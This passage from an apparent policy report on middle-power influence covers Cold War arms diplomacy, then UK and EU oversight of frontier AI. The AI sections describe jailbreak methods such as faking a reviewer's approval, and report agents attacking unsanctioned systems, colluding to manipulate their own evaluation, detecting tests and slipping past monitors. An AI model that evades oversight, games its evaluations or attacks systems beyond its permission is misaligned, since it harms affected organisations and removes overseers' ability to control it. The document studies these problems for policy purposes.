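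Schmidt's success badly weakened him at home. In 1981 a protest in Bonn drew 300,000 people, according to DW, and many of the protesters blamed the United States and their own government more than the Soviet Union. Much of his own party turned against the missiles, and that opposition helped bring down his government in autumn 1982.

To calm the protests, Schmidt's government spent 1981 lobbying for a "zero option", in which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Reagan adopted the idea that November. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* attributes this to a "weird coalition" between the West German government and opponents of arms control in the Pentagon, who liked the proposal because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it. State Department officials who favoured arms control were worried for the same reason. Schmidt said on television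 that the Americans had adopted the idea after long talks with his government. He probably helped, but he was backing one side of an American argument, and it is hard to know whether that side would have won without him.

The Soviet Union did reject it. Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, accepted the missiles but lobbied for a compromise offer that would show voters the Americans were trying to reach an agreement. The United States made several such offers during 1983, but none led to a deal. The first Pershings arrived in November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out the next day.

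Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreement on missiles in Europe, but Gorbachev insisted on a single package that included limits on Reagan's planned missile defences. Reagan called this "a major step backward" in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

Gorbachev gave way on 28 February 1987. Two days before, Andrei Gromyko had suggested to the Politburo that they "tear the SS-20s from the package", according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). The Soviet Union later made a further concession by agreeing to scrap its new SS-23 missiles, according to History News Network. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December. The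 U.S. State Department's *Milestones* describes it as the first treaty to require the destruction of existing weapons. The treaty also allowed intrusive inspections.

Gorbachev's decisions explain why agreement came in 1987. The Europeans had asked for much the same bargain in 1981, and two earlier Soviet leaders had refused it. Reagan's wish to eliminate nuclear weapons, which he showed at Reykjavik, made him readier than many of his advisers to accept. Allied influence does more to explain the terms. Without the 1979 decision, the United States would have had no comparable missiles in Europe to trade, and the zero option gave both sides a formula once they were ready to agree.

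West Germany's influence is easier to judge in 1987, because it and the United States then wanted different things. The Soviet Union proposed a "second zero", eliminating missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Kohl's party objected that this would leave only shorter-range weapons, which would explode in East or West Germany. Kohl wanted to keep some of the longer-range missiles. But George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told the allies that the alternative to a second zero was to modernise NATO's missiles in that range, which Kohl's government could not have persuaded voters to accept.

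The Americans delayed their reply to the Soviet proposal until West Germany had decided its position. NATO's communiqué that June repeated the German coalition's compromise almost word for word. The Americans had consulted West Germany far more fully than they ever consulted Attlee or Macmillan, but it still had to accept the second zero.

One dispute remained, over 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles that belonged to West Germany but carried American warheads. Reagan assured Kohl in June that they were not up for negotiation. By July American negotiators were hinting that they wanted West Germany to solve the problem for them, and German officials feared taking the blame if the treaty failed. On 26 August Kohl announced that he would scrap the missiles if the treaty took effect. American pressure was only part of the reason, because his own foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had also pressed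 him to do it.

An ally whose consent is needed for a weapon has more influence before deployment than when its patron is about to reach a deal with a rival, because holding out at that point means being blamed for wrecking the deal. Middle powers might face the same problem if the United States and China came close to an AI agreement that neglected their interests.

The INF Treaty removed only about 3% of the world's nuclear weapons, according to Geiger. It ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew (National Security Archive, *INF Treaty, 1987-2019*, 2019).

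### New Zealand's port ban, 1984 to 1987

While West Germany bargained over weapons it was willing to host, New Zealand refused to host any, even for a few days in port. The Labour Party under David Lange won the July 1984 election after promising to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. New Zealand still wanted to stay in ANZUS, its 1951 alliance with Australia and the United States.

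The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any ship had nuclear weapons on board. This kept the information from the Soviet Union and spared the navy an argument in each port. But New Zealand could not enforce its ban without knowing which ships were armed, so the two policies conflicted even over ships that carried no nuclear weapons. Japan had a similar ban and avoided the problem by assuming that visiting American ships complied.

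In January 1985 the United States asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, an old destroyer with conventional engines, to New Zealand. The ship could fire nuclear weapons but probably had none aboard, and both navies hoped that Lange would let it in. His government refused because it could not be sure the ship carried no nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and cut back the intelligence it shared, though it did not restrict trade. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security guarantee.

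New Zealand's parliament passed the port ban into law in June 1987. The prime minister may approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that the ship carries no nuclear weapons, and can decide this without asking the ship's government. The United States still objected, because approving one ship and refusing another would reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons, and it wanted to keep that secret.

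American officials reacted so strongly because they feared that other allies would follow. New Zealand's ports mattered little to the US Navy, but Japan's mattered a great deal. The punishment probably helped discourage imitation. In 1988 the Danish parliament voted that the government should tell visiting warships about Denmark's ban on nuclear weapons. After American and British protests and an early election, the Danish government settled for a milder reminder.

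A few years later, in September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. This met most of New Zealand's objections, but there is little reason to think New Zealand caused it. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who controlled Soviet weapons, and Bush wanted the Soviet Union to make similar cuts. The US Navy had also started retiring some of its short-range nuclear weapons in 1989. After the announcement, the Navy still refused to discuss individual ships.

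The two countries repaired their relations slowly. In 2016 the USS *Sampson* became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years, after the prime minister, John Key, decided that it met the law's conditions. The United States had accepted a visit on New Zealand's terms, but American destroyers no longer carried nuclear weapons by then, so Key conceded nothing by approving it.

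New Zealand therefore won autonomy but very little influence. It had not asked for much influence, since Lange's government said its policy was not for export. The political scientist Amy Catalinac, in a 2010 article on why the country left ANZUS, also explains the ban as a bid for autonomy. The ban succeeded on that measure. The main opposition party had fought the ban but accepted it in 1990, and the law is still in force.

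New Zealand could risk its port ban because it had no dangerous neighbour and kept its alliance with Australia. In Snyder's terms, it had little to lose from abandonment. West Germany could not have taken the same risk. But the conditions that made the ban low-risk for New Zealand also made it easy for the United States to tolerate, because the US Navy could use other ports.

A small country that barred untested AI models would be in much the same position. It might protect its own residents from some harms, while developers went on building the models for everyone else. It would also need to know which models had passed which tests, and the companies might refuse to tell it.

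### Sweden and the seismologists, 1976 to 1996

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, partly because governments could not agree on how to tell a small one from an earthquake. Sweden had good seismologists and a seat on the disarmament committee in Geneva, but no alliance with either superpower and nothing it could threaten to withhold. In 1976 the committee accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide system for sharing seismic data. Swedes chaired the group for the next twenty years, first Ulf Ericsson and then, from 1982, Ola Dahlman.

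The group's job was deliberately limited to working out how to collect and exchange data. It did not judge whether the resulting system would be good enough to police a ban. Governments that opposed a ban could therefore send scientists without conceding anything, and American and Soviet experts worked together in the group through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

An explosion pushes outward in every direction from a point near the surface, while most earthquakes come from rock slipping along a fault, often many kilometres down. An earthquake usually produces larger surface waves than an explosion that sends equally strong waves through the earth's interior. Seismologists can therefore compare the two kinds of wave to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and can rule out an explosion if the source is deeper than people could have drilled.

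Very small tests are harder to identify. For explosions in hard rock like that at the main Soviet test site, seismologists have estimated the magnitude *m* from the yield *Y*, in kilotons, as *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

| Test | Estimated magnitude |
|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.2 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.5 |
| 0.1 kilotons | 3.7 |
| 1 kiloton in a very large cavity, with the signal reduced 70 times | 2.6 |

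Thousands of earthquakes and many mine blasts reach magnitude 3 each year. More stations could reduce the size of test that a country could hide, but never to zero. Seismologists could answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban, but they could not settle whether the tests that might escape detection mattered, which was a military and political question.

The group tried out its system three times. In 1984 stations in more than thirty countries exchanged measurements that analysts had taken from their recordings. In 1991 they exchanged the recordings themselves, and in 1995 a larger network began sending data to an experimental centre near Washington.

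Sweden also tried political pressure. In May 1984 its prime minister, Olof Palme, joined the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico and Tanzania in the Six-Nation Initiative, which called for a halt to the nuclear arms race. The six countries later offered to help monitor a pause in testing, and at a meeting in Mexico in August 1986 they proposed sending experts to the test sites.

Gorbachev had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and welcomed the offer. In July 1986 his government had let a private American group place seismometers near its test site in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration kept testing and said it would need to for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. Better monitoring could not overcome that objection. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

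The politics changed only with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union stopped testing again in 1991, the US Congress imposed a pause in 1992, and President Clinton extended it. Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The group's work was ready by then, and the treaty's monitoring system used its idea of about fifty main seismic stations backed by a larger supporting set.

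The treaty opened for signature in September 1996, twenty years after the group first met, but it has still not entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents argued, among other things, that verification was inadequate. The monitoring network operates anyway. In October 2006, when it was only partly built, it detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which yielded less than a kiloton.

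Sweden's experts made a test-ban treaty easier to negotiate once the nuclear powers wanted one, and probably saved years of work. This took some research money and a great deal of patience. The experts did not persuade those powers to stop testing, which is what one would expect if a state with little to offer or withhold cannot win a major concession by persuasion alone.

Like the seismologists, government bodies that test AI models offer expertise rather than threats, but they usually need the developer to provide the model. The seismologists didn't need anyone's permission to detect tests, because seismic waves cross borders.

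### The four cases compared

Portugal asked for the least and got its main concession within two years of the dispute beginning. The two efforts that contributed to arms treaties took ten and twenty years, and neither produced a treaty until the superpowers had their own reasons to sign. New Zealand got what it wanted within its own waters almost at once.

| Case | Lever | Cost to the weaker state | Result | Rival explanation |
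|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1961–63 | An expiring agreement on a base that the United States could not quickly replace | Low: strained relations and threats of more criticism | No official meetings with Roberto at the State Department or UN mission; softer American policy on Angola | The Cuban missile crisis; harsher UN resolutions |
| West Germany, 1977–87 | Consent to host missiles; the danger that it would lose confidence in NATO | High: mass protests and a split that helped bring down Schmidt | Deployment joined to talks; a formula later used in the INF Treaty | Gorbachev's concessions; Reagan's own aims; Pentagon support for the zero option |
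| New Zealand, 1984–87 | Access to its ports | Moderate: loss of the security guarantee, exercises and some intelligence | Autonomy in its own waters; little or no influence on the US Navy | The end of the Cold War explains the removal of nuclear weapons from ships in 1991–92 |
| Sweden, 1976–96 | Seismic expertise and a seat in the Geneva talks | Low: research money and twenty years of work | A monitoring design ready when negotiations began | The end of the Cold War and the American testing pause explain the treaty itself |

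## What government safety institutes have changed by testing models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied on expertise since 2023, much as Sweden's seismologists did. Its record is the best evidence so far on whether technical skill gives a middle power influence over frontier AI.

### How Britain tests an American model

AISI and the developer first agree on terms. British law does not oblige a company to sign, and either side can walk away.

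The company then decides how much to hand over. Testers with ordinary customer access learn little about what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, so access is more useful when it includes a version with the safeguards switched off. When AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI supplied models that would not refuse requests, unpublished details of how the safeguards worked, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse.

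AISI chooses and runs the tests. In some, the model tries to break into a simulated corporate network. In others, experts try to jailbreak the model, or get it to answer requests that its safeguards should block. The UK government argued when it founded the institute that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A company that wants to know whether its model would really help someone build a biological weapon may not find a better tester than AISI.

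AISI reports flaws privately to the developer so that the company can fix them before attackers learn of them. It later publishes some of its results, usually without details that would help someone repeat an attack.

| Step | What happens | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The two sides settle what AISI may test and what stays confidential | Either side |
| Access | The company supplies a model, with or without its safeguards | The company, or the US government through export controls |
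| Evaluation | AISI chooses and runs the tests | AISI; the company can also withdraw access |
| Private report | AISI describes the flaws it found | AISI, if the details are classified |
| Response | The company fixes the flaws, disputes them or does nothing | The company |
| Publication | AISI releases some of its results | AISI; the company can object to the release of confidential material |

The company can stop the process at most of these steps. AISI's main power is over what it tells the public.

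### AISI and its American counterpart

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It grew out of a government task force with £100 million to spend. According to Eastern Eye, critics at the time expected it to slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work. The institute is part of a government ministry and has no regulatory powers. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

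On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that frontier models would bring their own cyber vulnerabilities into defence work. Others worried that the new name meant AISI would pay less attention to the danger of losing control of AI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in a letter that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI has kept working on both kinds of risk.

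AISI's budget is harder to determine. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). This was in addition to £200 million from the last Spending Review. The government did not announce how it would divide the £500 million, and only the testing is clearly AISI's work, so the whole sum should not be counted as the institute's budget.

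AISI's closest partner is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency, NIST. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and took its present name in June 2025. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

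In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated its two older ones, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Trump administration was also considering rules for vetting models that were somewhat similar to the British approach, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Britain may therefore have influenced American policy by example, although more dangerous models gave the administration its own reason to act.

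A month later the White House assigned a new group to do work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo reported that CAISI would continue to test models but might not be able to share its findings with the public.

These changes both weaken and strengthen AISI's bargaining position. An American company that can get a thorough government test at home needs a British one less. But if CAISI cannot publish, other countries will depend more on AISI for evidence about American models.

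### The other institutes and their network

Japan and Singapore set up safety institutes in the first half of 2024, and South Korea and Canada followed that November. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, much less than Britain spends. Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. Unlike these institutes, the EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, which lets it demand information from developers and evaluate their models.

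Most other institutes are in AISI's position or a weaker one. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body without any power to act on its findings.

The institutes have worked together since November 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the scores. In a second exercise, led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were somewhat weaker on average outside English, and the automated grading made enough mistakes that people had to check it.

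The models in both exercises had open weights, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. The network has given newer institutes practice and moved them towards common methods, which should make it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result as one country's mistake. But there is much less public evidence that the network has changed what frontier developers do. The AI Security Institute has also made agreements outside the network's joint exercises, and lists a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

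### Safeguards that developers changed

The best-documented changes date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found. NIST (2025) confirmed that both companies had made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work with AISI.

The fastest fix came after CAISI, the American institute, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent could take control of the session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

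AISI focused on ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies.

Anthropic let both institutes attack the filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. The testers got past them in several ways, for example by falsely claiming that a human reviewer had already approved a request. One attack disguised harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

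These cases are good evidence that testing can change a safeguard. In each one, the testers reported a particular weakness and the company then fixed it, so coincidence is unlikely. The companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but NIST's account agrees with theirs. The cases are weaker evidence of British influence, because the Americans found some of the flaws and the companies wanted to fix all of them. The companies' own testers might also have found them later.

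Safeguards did improve over the same period. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI's testers had found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system they tested. Finding one for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model but more than seven hours on another released six months later. AISI's reports and the companies' own spending on better filters probably both contributed, but the times alone don't show how much each did.

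Neither company's account of the 2025 tests described a delayed launch. The clearest example of a government causing a delay comes from the US. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI decided to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The US government had just forced Anthropic to suspend two models, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. AISI has no similar power to back up its requests.

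Institutes can also change how developers test. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Anthropic built Petri, a tool for finding bad behaviour in models, on top of it. In October 2026 AISI also issued technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate models, which Daws (2026) describes in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. The influence of shared software is easier to trace than that of guidance, because anyone can see which tools depend on it. But using the software does not commit a developer to act on a bad result.

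### Tests without a known effect on the developer

More often, AISI has tested a model and published the result without any sign that the developer changed its plans.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether the model would attack systems it had no permission to touch when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so the result measured what the model would attempt. OpenAI went on to release the model with more protection than the tested version had. The test may still have led OpenAI to strengthen the filters, but AISI's announcement describes no such change.

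On 1 December 2026 AISI published another test, in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network that its designers had tried to make secure. Most such exercises contain a weakness that the designers planted, but this one did not. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models broke in. OpenAI had again let the testers disable the safeguards. That generous access gave other governments important information about the threat, but it is not evidence that Britain changed a decision at OpenAI.

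Tests like these can have more effect at home. In April 2026, around the time AISI was reporting on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, two ministers wrote to British businesses. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), warned that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. British firms could improve their defences whether or not Anthropic changed anything.

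AISI also had to change its own methods after agents took unsanctioned actions during a test. It disclosed in July 2026 that its testers had asked the agents only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. When it later tested GPT-6 Astra, AISI used Petri to simulate the whole scenario, so that nothing the model did could reach a real target. Simulation is safer, but a model may behave differently if it detects the simulation.

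The disclosure was awkward for an institute that asks companies to be open about their failures, but it probably made those requests more credible. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that month affected the political debate more. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee chair asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

### The letter of 29 November 2026

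By November AISI's main concern was how much AI companies were using their models to build better ones. Its directors explained this to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had it published the next day.

Companies call the full automation of this work recursive self-improvement. The directors wrote that it "has come a lot closer in recent months". The German blog ai-monitor summarises their figures in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). OpenAI's researchers each directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, the agents finished almost half of the research tasks that lasted several hours. At Anthropic, AI models led 26% of research and development under human supervision,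 up from less than 1% in February.

METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but with substantial uncertainty.

Hacking ability was growing quickly as well. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. That change raises the growth in task length over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold. AISI found that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

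The letter also described problems with oversight. About 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flagged some 100,000 records of their activity, and people read about 50 of them. If 20 of the flagged records showed something serious, staff reading 50 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 20. Staff can do much better by reading the most alarming records first, but they then rely on the monitor to rank them correctly.

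AI monitors also made mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it checked another model's behaviour, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have contained convincing excuses for the violations.

In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to hide this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it notices a test. If testers fool it only 15% of the time, they will record misbehaviour in 1.5% of runs and badly underestimate the danger. A good result is harder to trust when the model recognised the test, although this doesn't prove that the model behaved better because of it.

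The directors also gave new details of the Hugging Face breach. Around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated over five days to manipulate their own evaluation, and about 700 then took part in the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

Companies now use their most capable models internally for months before outsiders can test them. A test shortly before release therefore comes too late to catch dangers that arise while a company uses the model to build its successor. This is a serious problem for AISI, whose influence has depended largely on testing before release. It would need access to models earlier, when companies have more commercial secrets to protect.

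Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to MPs, and The Straits Times quotes it in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were more definite that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", and they found no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

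In a technical primer published with the letter, the AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that people still set research priorities and that progress could slow as well as speed up. It also set out steps developers could take and evidence that would help governments follow what was happening. Much of the evidence in the letter came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI could describe their internal use of AI only as far as the companies or METR had disclosed it.

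After the letter, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. He also called for developers to report incidents quickly and for independent experts to check how they manage risks. He plans to seek international agreement on these points in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He has also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

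AISI's expertise had clearly influenced its own government. It is too early to know whether the companies will do what Burnham asked. That same week, on 4 December, one of them, Anthropic, declined to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR report, saying the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. The committee's chair asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, writing that such reasoning reinforced fears that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

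### Whether expertise buys influence

AISI's supporters can cite the flaws that companies fixed in 2025, while its critics can cite Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the institute first. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. After the release, Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey questioned Burnham about the decision in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

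Later that month, there were reports that AISI would not get new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*). But relations did not break down entirely. AISI published its test of GPT-6 Astra three days later and had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. In its December letter to the committee, Anthropic wrote that it greatly valued its work with AISI. Companies seem to cooperate on some models and not others, and they decide which.

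American testing may help to explain the refusals. CAISI had widened its agreements that spring, and alliance theory predicts that a junior partner loses influence once its patron finds a substitute. The timing fits this explanation, but a company could also have refused because it was in a hurry or wanted to protect commercial secrets. Comparing which models each institute received, and how long it had to test them, would give better evidence than the timing.

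Even when AISI gets a model to test, it cannot order the company to fix anything or postpone a launch. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants AI developers to be licensed, argues for a regulator with these powers and says the British government has already promised to establish AISI in law. Legal status would change little unless Parliament also gave the institute a right to test models or to act on the results.

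AISI might also go easy on companies because it needs their permission to test their models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as trying to stay in touch with the leading developers while responding to louder calls for regulation. AISI has nevertheless published embarrassing findings about named models, though outsiders cannot tell what it decided to leave out. Its critical report on GPT-6 Astra came out just after the news that it might lose access, which suggests that keeping access was not its main concern.

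Open models offer a partial check on whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) treats closed models softly to keep its access to them, because it has no access to lose with open models. If its reports on open models were consistently harsher than its reports on closed models with similar flaws, the suspicion of soft treatment would be stronger. AISI reports that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

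Parliament could provide another check, but it has had trouble arranging to meet AISI. In September 2026 a committee chair complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

The institute's case for itself has never depended on having the power to compel companies. The government argued in 2023 that it could not regulate AI well until it understood the technology better, and that evidence from testing would prepare the way for international rules. AISI says that it works with developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed". Sunak's argument is more political. He says that companies should not "mark their own homework" and that democratic institutions should check it.

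The argument about understanding is persuasive, because without AISI Burnham would have had to rely much more on the companies' own descriptions of their models. Sunak's argument is harder to reconcile with the present arrangement, because the companies still decide what to submit for testing. Developers that cooperate with AISI get expert help in finding flaws they would want to fix anyway, but a developer that refuses can still launch its model on schedule, though it may face awkward questions in Parliament.

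## What laws outside the United States and China have changed

Parliament could stop developers from bypassing AISI by requiring a test, a report or a safeguard as a condition of doing business in Britain. Several governments have begun to write such conditions into law, and the European Union has gone furthest.

### Comply, adapt or leave

European governments can set terms for selling AI to Europeans, even for American companies they cannot directly control. The EU's AI Act does this through rules for general-purpose models that apply to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

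A developer facing such a law can change its product everywhere, make a local version or withdraw. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, then returned four weeks later with a local version that included an age check. Meta partly withdrew from the EU in 2024, when its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based there.

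Suppose a developer makes a profit of 100 a year from a market. The table gives invented costs for four demands a government might make.

| Demand | Comply everywhere | Comply only locally | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the regulator a risk report | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Wait six months before each release | 300 | 50 | 100 |
| Publish trade secrets | 400 | Impossible | 100 |

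If one country's law required a report, a developer would write it for that market alone. If the law required changes to the model, the developer would retrain it for everyone, because building and maintaining two models costs more than improving one. It would delay a release only for local customers, since a worldwide delay would let its rivals get ahead. It would leave the market rather than publish its secrets, because they would spread to other countries.

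Only the retraining would benefit people elsewhere. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave the name "Brussels effect" to the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which happens because firms find one worldwide standard cheaper than several. A large market makes withdrawal expensive, but its size alone doesn't make a worldwide change cheaper than a local one. If the market were worth only 5, the developer would still send the report but would leave rather than retrain, so small countries acting alone should expect mainly paperwork.

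### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

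A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show that it complies by other means. The text of the safety and security chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out the process:

1. The company writes a safety framework. It defines tiers of risk in advance, says what safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when its models will reach the next one.
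2. It runs light tests throughout development, at points it has chosen beforehand.
3. Before putting the model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
5. It reports what it did to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

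These procedures are demanding, but the company sets its own tiers and makes the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgement only if it has the staff and access to check it.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

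### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them for the first year (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on sale by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In the meantime the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in education and biometrics, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual imagery of children or of people who have not consented. Lawfare's *How Much Power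 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over GPAI developers.

Those powers took effect on schedule in August 2026. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, and restrict its sale. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

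The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

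In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A month later the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

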